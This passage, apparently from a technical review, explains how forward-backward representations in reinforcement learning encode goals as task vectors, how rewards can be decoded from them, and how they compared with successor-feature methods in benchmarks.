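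Matching a specialist was a good result for a method that had not been trained for any particular kind of task, but the evidence is thin by later standards. The experiments used only three seeds, and the Ms. Pacman runs with 50 and 100 dimensions stopped after 200 rounds instead of 800, so the final scores in that game come from training runs of different lengths. Goal-reaching is also the simplest use of the method, since $z$ is $B(g)$ and there is no reward to estimate.

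The experiments also relied on more human guidance than learning without rewards might suggest. In FetchReach and Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave $B$ only a position as input, though they did not assign meanings to its individual output coordinates. They present this restriction as a way to use prior knowledge. If the rewards of interest depend only on where the player is, $B$ does not need to represent the monsters or the rest of the screen. The theorem still holds for all rewards that depend on position, including ones that are not weighted sums of the position coordinates. But a task such as staying far from the nearest monster cannot then be expressed as a vector $z$, because $B$ has no information about monsters.

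Touati and Ollivier also gave trained agents a more distinctive test, using tasks that a goal-reaching method cannot take on after training. The agents had to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden places, reach the nearer of two goals, and choose between a small reward close by and a large one further away. For two goals $g_0$ and $g_1$, the researchers set $z=B(g_0)+B(g_1)$. The values of separate goal-reaching policies cannot be added like this, but FB adds only the task vectors, and $F$ then describes the policy for the combined task. The agents succeeded in the examples shown, although in Ms. Pacman one took a detour when a monster appeared on the direct route to its goal. The paper plots example paths but gives no success rates for these tasks, so the results show that one trained agent can carry out such tasks, but not how reliably.

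## What the embeddings encode, and how far they can be read as goals

Touati and Ollivier could set combined tasks because adding and subtracting the vectors of states gives new task vectors. Recovering the goal from a vector inside a trained agent is harder, and how far it is possible depends on what counts as reading. The mathematics supports *writing* a known goal into $z$ and, with some losses, *decoding* the reward that a given $z$ stands for, but it gives almost no basis for *naming* what a single coordinate of $z$ measures.

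### Writing a goal into the vector

The task vector for "reach $g$" is $B(g)$, so the same vector represents a place and the task of reaching it. Touati and Ollivier tested combinations of goals by plotting the highest score, $\max_a F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$, at every point of their continuous maze. With $z=B(g_0)+B(g_1)$, the plot showed two separate basins of attraction, one for each goal.

How much of this arithmetic works depends on $B$. It can fail even on the ring of cells, where two coordinates are enough to reach any single cell. If the ring has twelve cells, arranged like the hours on a clock, then $B(s)$ is a cosine and a sine that give the direction of the hour hand at hour $s$. The agent moves to the cell whose direction is closest to that of $z$ and stays there.

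| Intended task | $z$ | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Reach 4 | $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ | Goes to 4 |
| Reach the nearer of 12 and 4 | $(0.5,\,0.87)$ | Goes to 2, where there is no reward |
| Reach the nearer of 12 and 6 | $(0,\,0)$ | Has no basis for choosing |
| Reach 12 and avoid 3, with $z=B(12)-B(3)$ | $(1,\,-1)$ | Goes to 10 or 11, and if it starts at 4, it walks through 3 |

On a clock face, the vectors for 12 and 4 add up to exactly the vector for 2. With only two coordinates, every task becomes "go to one place". The trained agents had dozens of coordinates, which can represent many more combinations, but not all of them.

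### Decoding a reward from the vector

Suppose we have only $z$ and the trained networks. If the reward behind $z$ is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $B$, say $r(s)=B(s)^{\top}w$, then $z=\mathbb{E}_\rho[rB]=\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^{\top}]\,w$. Solving for $w$ gives the reward:

$$r_z(s)=B(s)^{\top}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[BB^{\top}]\big)^{-1}z.$$

*I-BFM* (2026), which applies FB to humanoid robots, uses this formula to define a vector's reward. When training has made the matrix in the middle equal to the identity, the reward of a state is $B(s)^{\top}z$, and states whose vectors point the same way as $z$ get the highest reward. In the two-state example, $z=(0,\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2})$ decodes to the original reward of 0 in L and 1 in R.

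Touati and colleagues added a second loss to FB training that fits $F(s,a,z)^{\top}z$ directly as the Q-function for the decoded reward $r_z$, since this product is the only part of $F$ that affects the choice of action. In their version, $\pi_z$ is trained on $r_z$, so the decoded reward is more than an interpretation of the vector added afterwards.

On the clock, the matrix is half the identity, so the vector for a goal decodes to twice the cosine of the angle to that goal. The reward is 2 at the goal, 1.73 in the cells next to it, 0 a quarter of the way around and $-2$ on the opposite side. A user who wanted to reward one cell has therefore set a positive reward across almost half the ring. For the pair of goals at 12 and 4 o'clock, the decoded reward peaks at 2 o'clock, midway between them, so anyone who plots it before running the agent will notice the mistake.

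The two embeddings also give a second map. For a fixed $z$, the product $F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(x)$ predicts how much time the agent will spend near each $x$, relative to the data. Comparing the two maps separates what the agent is rewarded for from what merely happens along the way. Take the corridor robot in cell 1, with the charger worth 10 in cell 4 and the puddle costing 4 in cell 3. An exact FB representation would give:

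| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded reward | 0 | 0 | −4 | 10 |
| Predicted time after a step right | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The decoded reward penalizes crossing the water, even though the time the robot spends there would suggest that the water is as much a goal as the charger.

The decoded reward for a whole maze can be shown in one picture, but a walking robot's state has dozens of dimensions. To interpret the robot's decoded reward, a person would have to look at examples, such as the recorded states where it is highest, and guess what they have in common.

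### What F and B refer to

Both maps depend on $B$, which no one designed. A theorem by Touati and Ollivier describes what it contains. Fix one $z$, and let $F$ and $B$ minimize the squared difference between $F^{\top}B$ and the true density $m^{\pi_z}$. If the networks are flexible enough and the data cover every state, then

$$(\operatorname{Cov}B)\,F(s,a,z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tB(s_{t+1})\,\Big|\,s,a,\pi_z\Big],$$

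$$(\operatorname{Cov}F)\,B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\rho}\big[m^{\pi_z}(s,a,x)\,F(s,a,z)\big].$$

Here $\operatorname{Cov}B$ is the average of $BB^{\top}$ over the data, and $\operatorname{Cov}F$ is the same for $F$. These matrices only correct for coordinates that are stretched or correlated. In the first equation, $F$ adds up the $B$-vectors of the states the agent will pass through, so it holds the successor features of $B$ and loosely encodes a state's future. In the second, $B(x)$ is an average of $F$ over all starting points, weighted towards those that lead to $x$ most often. Touati and Ollivier call these averages *predecessor features*, and they loosely encode a state's past.

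We can check both equations on the two-state example, with the policy that goes to R. Switching from L leads to a discounted time of 2 in R, so $F$ should be $2B(R)=(0,2\sqrt2)$, and it is. For the past of L, only two choices lead to any time there: staying in L and switching from R. Both have $F=(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$, and the weighted average on the right is also $(\sqrt2,\sqrt2)$. On the left,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2\\\sqrt2\end{pmatrix},$$

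as it should be.

The two equations describe the embeddings only in terms of each other, so we need an outside reference to interpret an unfamiliar vector. We can use the recorded states, computing $B(s)$ for each and finding the ones closest to the vector. The equation for the past is also weaker in practice, because it holds for one $z$ at a time, whereas all policies share the same $B$. Unless the factorization is exact, a trained $B$ is therefore a compromise between the pasts of many policies.

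Touati and Ollivier drew these neighborhoods with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbors stay close. For $F$ they set $z=0$, which gives every action the same score and makes the agent move at random. In the continuous maze, the map separated states on opposite sides of a wall and grouped those on the same side. The walls appeared as large dents, and smaller dents matched the number of steps needed to get past a wall. The map of the discrete maze showed its four rooms and their doors. In Ms. Pacman, both embeddings showed the loops of the game's corridors, even though $F$ received screen images and $B$ received only a position.

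This is good evidence that nearby vectors belong to places with similar routes, as Dayan had argued they should for two cells separated by a barrier. It reveals nothing about individual coordinates, though. The t-SNE method uses only the distances between vectors, and rotating all the vectors together leaves those distances unchanged. (Later maps of humanoid postures have the same limit.)

### Why the coordinates have no names

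Take any invertible matrix $C$ and define new embeddings

$$B'=CB,\qquad F'(s,a,z)=(C^{\top})^{-1}F(s,a,C^{-1}z).$$

Each task vector becomes $z'=Cz$. The two matrices cancel in every inner product, so the predictions, Q-values and policies stay the same. Touati and Ollivier point out that solutions are therefore never unique. Their penalty on $B$ rules out stretching but allows any rotation.

Turning the two-state example by 45° gives:

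| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| $B(L)$ | $(\sqrt2,\,0)$ | $(1,\,1)$ |
| $B(R)$ | $(0,\,\sqrt2)$ | $(-1,\,1)$ |
| $z$ for a reward of 1 in R | $(0,\,\tfrac{\sqrt2}{2})$ | $(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12)$ |
| Score for switching from L | 2 | 2 |

In the original version, the second coordinate of $z$ is the reward in R, up to a constant factor. After the rotation, no single coordinate means "R". For general rewards, the rotated vector is

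$$z=\Big(\tfrac{r(L)-r(R)}{2},\;\tfrac{r(L)+r(R)}{2}\Big),$$

so by luck its coordinates still have a meaning. The first measures how much better L is than R, and it alone decides what the agent does. A turn of 30° would give two mixtures without any such description, and the FB loss would be just as low. Two training runs could therefore produce agents that behave identically but have quite different numbers in $z$.

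Decoding avoids this problem because $C$ cancels when we put $B'$ and $z'$ into the formula for $r_z$, which leaves the reward unchanged. The function $r_z$ is therefore what we can hope to interpret, whichever coordinates the networks use.

A different penalty could single out one set of coordinates. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA*, Nakshbandi, An and Du (2026) added one to TD-JEPA, a related method that also turns a reward into a task vector but learns its state features by predicting future embeddings. They scale each state's vector to length $\sqrt d$ and penalize the sum of the absolute values of its coordinates, which is smallest when the vector lies along a single axis. They also proved that any penalty that rotations leave unchanged has no effect on vectors of fixed length. In our example, the sum for $B(L)$ is $\sqrt2$ in the original version and 2 in the rotated one, so this penalty would favor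 the original, which has one coordinate per state. However, they added the penalty to improve performance, and they leave the question of what the individual dimensions encode to future work.

### What a short vector leaves out

Rotation loses nothing, but cutting coordinates does. We can see how by keeping only one coordinate of the rotated example.

If we keep the first with its sign reversed, then $B(L)=-1$ and $B(R)=1$. The best $F$ is now the time spent in R minus the time spent in L, and a reward of 1 in R gives $z=\tfrac12$.

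| State and first action | $F$ | Score $Fz$ | True Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, stay | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| L, switch | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| R, stay | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| R, switch | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every score is too low by exactly 1, so the ranking of the actions is right and the agent still goes to R. The decoded reward is $-\tfrac12$ in L and $\tfrac12$ in R instead of 0 and 1, which preserves the goal but not the overall level of the reward.

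If we keep only the other coordinate, which is 1 in both states, a reward in L and a reward in R both give $z=\tfrac12$, and $F$ is 2 for every action. No decoder can therefore recover from $z$ which state was rewarded.

The prediction error favors the useless coordinate over the useful one, so predicting the future accurately doesn't guarantee a good encoding of goals. Averaged over the policies that go to L and to R, and over all four pairs of state and action, the mean squared error in the density is 2 for the constant and 4 for the coordinate that separates the states. The constant captures the total time a policy spends across all states, which is the same for every policy. This is the largest regularity in the successor measure, but it is irrelevant to any choice.

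An extension by Touati and Ollivier helps with this by adding an action-independent term $\bar m(s,z,x)$ to the prediction, so that $F^{\top}B$ only has to represent the differences between actions. With $\bar m=2$, the useful coordinate becomes exact. For example, when the goal is R, switching from L gives the correct densities, $2-2=0$ at L and $2+2=4$ at R.

For vectors of any length, a second theorem describes what survives. Fix $B$, let $F$ be the best match for it, and suppose that the data cover every state. Then $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal for $r_B$, the weighted sum of the coordinates of $B$ that comes closest to $r$ on the training data. In geometric terms, $r_B$ is the projection of $r$ onto the span of $B$. The proof is short:

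1. The leftover $r-r_B$ is uncorrelated with every coordinate of $B$. It contributes nothing to $\mathbb{E}_\rho[rB]$, so $r$ and $r_B$ have the same task vector.
2. Since $F$ holds the successor features of $B$, the score $F^{\top}z_r$ is the exact Q-function of $\pi_{z_r}$ for the reward $r_B$.
3. The policy is greedy for this score, and a policy that is greedy for its own Q-function is optimal.

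Decoding $z_r$ gives back exactly $r_B$. This is the task the agent received, which may differ from the one the user had in mind. If the user's reward is still available, we can compare it with $r_B$ before the agent acts. Otherwise, we can't tell from $z_r$ alone whether part of that reward is missing.

Touati and Ollivier bound the resulting loss in return, from any starting state, by

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s|r(s)-r_B(s)|.$$

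The two one-coordinate versions show that this number can be a poor guide to the actual loss. In both, the leftover has size $\tfrac12$ everywhere and the bound is 2. With the useful coordinate, the actual loss is zero, because a leftover that is the same in all states does no harm. With the constant coordinate, the leftover distinguishes the goal from its alternatives, so an agent that breaks ties badly can stay in L forever and lose the full 2.

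Touati and Ollivier also derive a finer bound, which sums, along the agent's path, the part of the reward that $B$ does not capture. Errors that change sign from step to step partly cancel, while errors that persist over a whole region accumulate, so it is best for a low-dimensional $B$ to capture smooth, large-scale rewards first. They expect training to favor these rewards because slowly varying patterns dominate the successor measure, but they have not proved it.

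Because the embeddings represent smooth rewards first, using few dimensions blurs the reward for a single goal into neighboring cells. On the clock, with two coordinates, the decoded reward in the neighboring cell is 87% of the reward at the goal. Adding pairs of cosines and sines that oscillate two, three or more times around the ring reduces this to 46% with six coordinates, 22% with eight and zero with ten. This fits the discrete maze, where the agent with 25 dimensions often stopped one cell short. When two neighboring cells score almost the same, a small error in the networks can reverse their order.

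Humanoid control has a similar problem, because features of finite length blur spatial precision. *BeJEPA* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (Cetin, Touati and Ollivier, 2024) for an analysis of this effect. The *BeJEPA* controller therefore adds a short-range prediction that corrects the robot's movements as it goes. A goal decoded from a short vector will probably be close to the right location but may not match it exactly.

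### Different vectors, same behavior

In the two-state example, every $z$ that favors R selects the same policy, and these vectors fill half the plane. Two of them can therefore be far apart and still produce the same behavior.

Doubling a reward doubles the length of $z$ without changing its direction. Researchers usually fix that length by keeping $z$ on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$, as *CrossBFM* (2026) describes. The vector can then express the relative importance of a task's parts, but not how much the task matters overall.

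The other common reason is a constant shift in the reward. Adding $c$ to the reward of every state adds $c\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[B]$ to $z$, but doesn't change the best policy as long as the agent cannot end an episode early. Rewards of 0 in L and 1 in R give $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ in the rotated coordinates, and rewards of 5 and 6 give $(-0.5,\,5.5)$. Scaling these to the sphere of radius $\sqrt2$ gives $(-1,\,1)$ and $(-0.13,\,1.41)$. The agent should go to R in both cases, but the size of the first coordinate, which decides this, has shrunk from 1 to 0.13. A trained network is therefore more likely to choose the wrong direction, and a reader comparing the two vectors would be unlikely to guess that they represent the same goal.

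The same ambiguity makes it hard to infer goals from behavior, which is the aim of *inverse reinforcement learning*. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows why for agents that earn a bonus for acting unpredictably. For any policy and any choice of values for each state at each time step, exactly one reward function makes the policy optimal with those values. One behavior is thus compatible with infinitely many rewards. Someone with access to $z$ and $B$ can identify more than someone who only watches the agent, because the formula for $r_z$ picks out the one reward that the task vector encodes.

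Reading $z$ as a goal only works if $z$ was computed from a reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the networks fixed and adjusts $z$ after computing it, so that the policy earns more of the true reward than it would with the $z$ computed from the projected reward. Tuning $z$ for performance in this way can make it a worse record of the task. In the clock example, the vector for "the nearer of 12 and 4" sends the agent to 2, where it earns nothing. The vector $B(12)$ would do much better, since the agent would reach one of the goals, but it decodes to "go to 12", which leaves out the second goal.

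Some researchers already use the language of goals for these vectors. *P-BFM* (2026), which studies humanoids walking over varied terrain, calls $z$ an "intent latent" because the same vector leads to different steps on different ground. The term is reasonable for a $z$ computed from a reward, as in that paper, but too strong for one that someone has tuned to maximize return.

### Tests on trained networks

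Most of the evidence so far comes from algebra or from pictures of small mazes. Only a few studies have examined embeddings like these in larger networks, and the closest ones study something slightly different from FB.

Nakshbandi and colleagues mapped the decoded reward for a simulated four-legged robot that has to reach a goal in a maze. They used 50-dimensional vectors inferred from reward samples. With ordinary TD-JEPA training, the decoded reward was high across nearly the whole room containing the goal, so the map didn't show where in the room the goal was. With the sparsity penalty, the decoded reward peaked at the goal and fell off towards the edges of the room.

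They also measured how closely the decoded reward followed a linear relationship with distance from the goal or, in tasks without a goal position, with the true reward. In six of nine domains, the sparse version had a significantly better linear fit at almost every sample size from 10,000 upwards. More samples did not close the gap, which suggests that the blur comes from the features and not from a shortage of reward data. In a puzzle task, the fit was close to zero for both versions. Distance to a goal may be a poor measure for a puzzle, and straight-line distance in a maze ignores the walls, which these embeddings are supposed to take into account. The sparse version also succeeded more often on the navigation, manipulation and puzzle tasks, averaging 48.4%, against 38.0% for ordinary TD-JEPA and 39.0% for FB.

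Yan and colleagues tested how well linear readouts, weighted sums fitted to predict a known quantity, could recover physical quantities from the embeddings of BeJEPA and BFM-Zero. BFM-Zero is an FB-based humanoid controller, which they retrained with the robot's position and heading as inputs. Body velocity and the height of the robot's base were easier to read from BeJEPA, while position and orientation were about equally readable from both. They note that a low score does not show that the information is absent, since a nonlinear readout might still recover it.

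Fitting a linear readout of height from $B$, as a weighted sum $B(s)^{\top}w$, is the same calculation as projecting the reward "be high up" onto the span of $B$. A good fit means that FB can represent this task, and a poor fit means that most of it would be lost. The weights also give the task vector for raising the agent's height, $z=\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^{\top}]\,w$. A direction in the embedding space can therefore be interpretable even though single coordinates are not. If a rotation moves the direction, fitting the readout again will find it.

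In other kinds of networks, researchers look for such directions without choosing the quantities beforehand. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few of them. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies one to a robot policy that acts on camera images and a written instruction. To test whether the policy uses a direction, the researchers hold the direction's activation at a high value while the policy runs, a method called *steering*. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the directions found in a game-playing agent with human-defined concepts, such as which shape or bucket the agent selected.

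As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a sparse-autoencoder study of $F$, $B$ or $z$, or a steering experiment on directions found that way. FB would be unusually well suited to such an experiment because the decoding formula predicts the result. Adding $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_\rho[BB^{\top}]\,w$ to a task vector should add exactly $\alpha B(s)^{\top}w$ to the reward that the agent pursues. If steering along a height direction did not change the agent's height as the added reward should, either the readout or the trained policy would be wrong, and the experimenter could check each separately.

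## 2022 onward: learned embeddings against chosen features

An FB agent's goal has to be decoded from its task vector because the vector's coordinates are unlabeled. Hand-designed features don't require this work, so FB needs some other advantage to justify it. Touati and Ollivier had compared FB only with goal-reaching methods. In 2022, Touati and colleagues ran a much larger test against successor features, using ten different methods to obtain the features.

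### The 2022 benchmark

The test had 13 tasks in four simulated environments. In the maze, a point moves through four rooms to reach any of 20 goals, which together count as one task. The two-legged Walker stands, walks, runs and flips. The Cheetah walks and runs, forwards and backwards, and the four-legged Quadruped stands, walks, runs and jumps. Nearly all the agents learned from three fixed datasets, which the exploration methods RND, APS and Proto had collected, and every combination ran with ten random seeds. The vectors had 50 coordinates, or 100 in the maze. After training, the researchers gave the agent 10,000 reward samples for each task, except in the maze, where they gave it the goal directly.

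The yardstick was TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trained on the same data with the task's rewards attached. TD3 needs a new agent for every task, so its score estimates how well one can do with the data. Averaged over all tasks and datasets, FB reached 81% of that score, and 85% on the RND data. Successor features built on *Laplacian* features came second with 74%. The others did well in some environments and failed in others, as the average returns on the RND data show (the maximum is 1,000):

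| Features | How the agent obtains them | Maze | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB | Factorize the successor measures of all policies $\pi_z$ | 710 | 654 | 513 | 606 |
| Laplacian | Find features that change slowly along recorded paths | 707 | 613 | 242 | 505 |
| Low-rank successor measure | As FB, but only for the policy that collected the data | 532 | 621 | 255 | 663 |
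| Low-rank transitions | Factorize the probabilities of the next state | 759 | 640 | 13 | 403 |
| Contrastive | Pull together states that are close on the same path | 736 | 117 | 357 | 332 |
| Inverse curiosity | Predict which action led from one state to the next | 4 | 511 | 350 | 198 |
| Transition model | Predict the next state | 8 | 527 | 267 | 702 |
| Latent transition model | Predict the features of the next state | 8 | 76 | 289 | 610 |
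| Autoencoder | Compress the state and reconstruct it | 4 | 422 | 277 | 536 |
| Random | Use an untrained network | 9 | 258 | 230 | 685 |

The tenth alternative, APS, learns features that distinguish policies by the states they visit. It could train only on data it had collected itself, and it performed poorly on that data.

FB leads in only two of the four columns, and its advantage is that it never fails badly. Random features beat it on the Quadruped, which suggests those tasks are a weak test of features. Inverse curiosity features beat it on the Cheetah with both other datasets, but they were poor on the Quadruped and useless in the maze. Even a mediocre agent gets a high percentage on the Quadruped with the Proto data, because TD3 itself did badly there. Touati and colleagues tuned the settings by hand on the Walker with RND data and reused them for every method, which avoids tuning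 to each task but may suit some methods better than others.

Another baseline learned its embeddings only from goal-reaching tasks, then averaged them, weighted by reward, as FB does with $B$. Using the variant of the goal reward that worked better on dense tasks, it reached 84% of the TD3 score in the maze and 62% on the Quadruped, but only 17% on the Walker and 2% on the Cheetah. Training only to reach single states was therefore not enough for rewards spread over many states.

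Touati and colleagues also offer a reason why long-range predictions give better features than one-step predictions. In continuous motion, the next state is close to the present one, so a single step hardly changes any smooth feature. Some features, called *eigenfunctions*, keep their shape under the average step and shrink by a constant factor. If two of them shrink by factors of 0.99 and 0.999, they look almost the same in a one-step model. Summed over a long future, with $\gamma$ close to 1, a factor of $1-\varepsilon$ becomes about $1/\varepsilon$, so the two features now have weights of about 100 and 1,000. Training a model with few coordinates on these sums therefore favors keeping the second feature over the first.

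These results do not show that FB beats hand-designed cumulants, because the benchmark did not include any. Nine of the ten alternatives used learned features and the tenth used random ones. For the Cheetah, a single hand-chosen feature, forward speed, would probably have done well. The running reward grows with speed up to 10 meters per second and the walking reward up to 2, so an agent that runs as fast as it can does well at both. A weight of $-1$ on the same feature covers the two backward tasks. But only a designer who knew the tasks in advance would have chosen just that feature, and it would not help with a task such as standing still at a particular spot.

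### Position in a maze

The maze comes closest to a test of features that a person would choose, which here would be the point's position, $(x,y)$, and its velocity. The autoencoder, the two transition models and the inverse curiosity features all scored below 10 there. Touati and colleagues believe that these networks had nothing to learn because the position was already a good description. Only 15% to 33% of the 100 independent directions available to these networks' features varied noticeably over the data, compared with all of them for FB and the Laplacian features.

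Features that describe the state well can still represent goals poorly. With $x$ and $y$ as features, every reward has the form $ax+by$, so any nonzero reward keeps increasing in one direction up to a wall. Suppose both coordinates run from $-1$ to $1$ and the data cover the square evenly. For a goal at $(0.5,\,0.5)$, the regression gives equal positive weights, and the fitted reward is highest in the corner at $(1,1)$. For a goal at $(0.5,\,0)$, it is highest along the whole right-hand wall. For a goal in the center, both weights are zero, so the reward is zero everywhere and the agent has no task.

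Forecasts from such features are easy to understand, though. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) used the same two features in a labyrinth, where the successor features give the agent's average discounted position. But these two coordinates cannot express the goal "go to this point and stay".

A designer who notices the problem can fix it by adding $x^2$ and $y^2$ to the list, since

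$$-(x-g_1)^2-(y-g_2)^2=2g_1x+2g_2y-x^2-y^2+\text{const}.$$

The weights $(2g_1,\,2g_2,\,-1,\,-1)$ then give a reward that peaks at the goal $(g_1,g_2)$, and halving the first two weights recovers the goal's position. So the maze result counts against raw coordinates but does not rule out named features in general. This list still cannot represent two goals at once. Adding their weight vectors produces a single peak midway between them, as on the two-coordinate clock.

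The maze results also show that a recognizable plot of embeddings is poor evidence that an agent can use them to pursue goals. When Touati and colleagues plotted the features with t-SNE, those from the autoencoder and the transition model reproduced the shape of the maze, yet agents using them could not navigate it. Agents using Laplacian features did well, although the plot of those features was hard to interpret.

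### Named cumulants cut into bins

Grimm, Higgins and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks*, had found another way to make position usable. They cut each named quantity into intervals, or bins, and gave every bin a cumulant of its own:

$$\varphi_{ij}(s)=\mathbf 1\{\text{quantity } i \text{ lies in bin } j\}.$$

Their environment was a square room with an agent, a circle and a square, and the agent could drag either shape while standing on it. The six quantities were the horizontal and vertical positions of all three. Each was divided into nine bins, which gave 54 cumulants, and the agent learned one policy for bringing each quantity into each bin. To set a task, the user picks a bin for every quantity that matters and gives it a weight of 1. Each quantity can be assigned one of its nine bins or left unspecified, so there are $10^6$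 such tasks for 54 policies.

The proof that the policies suffice assumes that moving one quantity leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the task is "square at the top right". The agent compares its policies by generalized policy improvement. A policy that moves the square to the right earns more than standing still until the square gets there, and nothing extra after that. The agent therefore keeps working on the easiest unmet requirement until it has met them all. This guarantees that it eventually reaches the goal, though not by the shortest route. Strictly speaking, the room breaks the assumption, because dragging a shape also moves the agent.

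The method still worked in practice. In tests with three random seeds and three tasks from each of seven classes, the agent almost immediately solved every class at least half of the time. It solved most tasks within about 50,000 steps, whereas a DQN that learned each task from scratch typically needed more than 400,000 to do as well. A method that discovers varied behaviors without named features learned to move the agent but never the objects.

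Grimm and colleagues also rotated the six quantities before binning them, and the agent did clearly worse. Rotation doesn't affect the rewards FB can express, because a rotated $B$ can still express exactly the same ones. It does matter with bins, because an interval of "the agent's height plus the circle's distance from the left" doesn't correspond to a place, and no weighted sum of such intervals restores the original bins. So with this method, the coordinates that are easiest for a person to read were also the most useful to the agent.

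*Predictive representations* (2024) describes such weights as "feature preferences", and here they do read like an instruction. However, they cannot express some goals, such as having the square at the top left or the bottom right but not in the other two corners. The cumulants reward columns and rows separately, so under any weights the two wanted corners have the same total reward as the two unwanted ones. The designer could add one cumulant for every combination of column and row, but this would take 81 for the square alone, and combinations of all six quantities would take 531,441.

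Grimm and colleagues did their work two years before FB existed, and nobody seems to have since compared FB with named features of this quality on the same tasks. The case for FB over hand-designed cumulants therefore rests on the range of rewards it can express.

### Choosing what B can see

A designer can take a middle course between naming every feature and naming none by choosing a few variables $g$ as the input to $B$. Touati and Ollivier did this in Ms. Pacman, where they gave $B$ only the player's position. $F$ still receives the full state, because anything in it may affect what happens next. The formulas stay the same with $B(g)$ in place of $B(x)$, and the reward can be any function of $g$, linear or not.

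In the room with the two shapes, $B$ could take the square's two coordinates as input. "Top left or bottom right" is then an ordinary reward, and its task vector is the average of $B(g)$ over the two corners, weighted by how often each appears in the data. Vectors with few dimensions would still blur rewards with very fine spatial detail.

This choice also makes the goal much easier to read. The coordinates of $z$ still have no names, but the decoded reward is now a function of variables that a person has named. If $B$ takes only a robot's height and forward speed as input, one can plot the decoded reward over those two axes, and a peak at low height and low speed means the goal is to crouch and move slowly. If speed were instead a hand-designed cumulant, a weight on it could only reward as much speed as possible, or as little.

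| | Named cumulants | FB with chosen variables | FB with the full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person chooses | Every feature | The inputs of $B$ | Nothing |
| Possible rewards | Weighted sums of the features | Functions of the chosen variables, within the span of $B$ | Functions of the whole state, within the span of $B$ |
| To read a task | Look at the weights | Plot the decoded reward | Compare states with high decoded reward |

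This approach still requires the designer to know which variables will matter. Touati and colleagues expect some such prior knowledge to be unavoidable in large problems. With successor features, the designer builds this knowledge into the features. FB requires less of it, because the designer only has to specify which variables matter and does not have to anticipate the tasks that will involve them.

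### Which learned features are best in theory

When no one knows in advance which variables will matter, the features have to be learned. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several zero-shot methods share the successor-feature framework but differ in their choice of features. In 2022, there was no precise theory of which features perform best.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, derived the best features for a restricted case. The agent pays a penalty for deviating from a reference policy $\pi_0$, such as the one that collected the data, and the size $T$ of the penalty is large. If the agent acts on an estimate $\hat Q$ of the reference policy's Q-function $Q$, its penalized return is approximately

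$$G(\pi_0)+\frac{1}{2T(1-\gamma)}\Big(\lVert Q\rVert_A^2-\lVert \hat Q-Q\rVert_A^2\Big),$$

where $G(\pi_0)$ is the return of the reference policy. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_A$ measures only how values differ between actions in the same state. An error that raises all actions equally costs nothing.

Good features should therefore represent the rewards for which the choice of action matters most, relative to the size of the reward. A constant reward ranks last because no action changes it, as in the two-state example, where the constant coordinate was useless to the agent. The best features capture broad patterns in the reward when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and fine detail when it is close to 0.

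Ollivier averaged the return over three kinds of random task: reaching a single goal, dense rewards with random values everywhere, and a few rewards of random sign and size scattered over the states. The best features turned out to be the same for all three. In a deterministic environment with $\gamma$ close to 1, they are the leading eigenfunctions of

$$\Delta^{-1}+(\Delta^{-1})^{*},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{Id}-\gamma P_{\pi_0},$$

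where $P_{\pi_0}$ describes one step under the reference policy and the star stands for the same operator with time reversed. Laplacian features come from $\Delta+\Delta^{*}$, and FB factorizes $\Delta^{-1}$ without making it symmetric. Neither is optimal in general, but of the methods in the 2022 benchmark they come closest, which may explain why they did best.

Ollivier also proved that the average Bellman error (the one-step inconsistency of the predictions) on new tasks depends only on the number of independent features. A practitioner therefore cannot use this error to choose between two feature sets of the same size. It is unclear how well the theory's approximation holds when the agent moves far from the reference policy. The paper also gives no algorithm for learning the optimal features, which would not come with names.

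### A vector for the behavior instead of the reward

Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, questioned whether the vector should encode the reward at all. The discounted time that an agent spends in a state has to balance the time that flows into it from earlier states and actions. These balance equations are linear and do not mention the policy, so the successor measures of all policies lie on one flat surface:

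$$M^{\pi}=b+\sum_i w_i^{\pi}\,\phi_i.$$

The environment determines the functions $b$ and $\phi_i$, and only the weights $w^{\pi}$ depend on the policy. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in L and may choose its first action divides a total time of 2 between L and R. Its times in L and R are $(2,0)+w\,(-1,1)$, where $w$ is the time in R. For any reward, the value is $2r(L)+w\,(r(R)-r(L))$, so the best $w$ is 2 if R has the higher reward and 0 if L does.

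Agarwal and colleagues learn the basis from a large supply of random policies, in which a seed number and the current state together determine each action. Training never has to look for the best action, and they suspect this is why their method stayed stable on the robot arm FetchReach while FB's success rate rose and then fell. For a new reward, a search finds the $w$ with the highest value that does not imply spending negative time anywhere. Di Ventura and colleagues reserve the strictest sense of "zero-shot" for methods whose compute requirements do not grow with the number of behaviors they encode, which excludes a search over behaviors.

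The vector $w$ carries different information from FB's task vector $z$. Rewards of $(0,1)$, $(1,3)$ and $(-5,0)$ all give $w=2$. From this value, a reader can correctly predict that the agent will go to R and stay there, but can't tell whether L was worthless or harmful. FB gives those rewards different values of $z$ if $B$ can express the difference.

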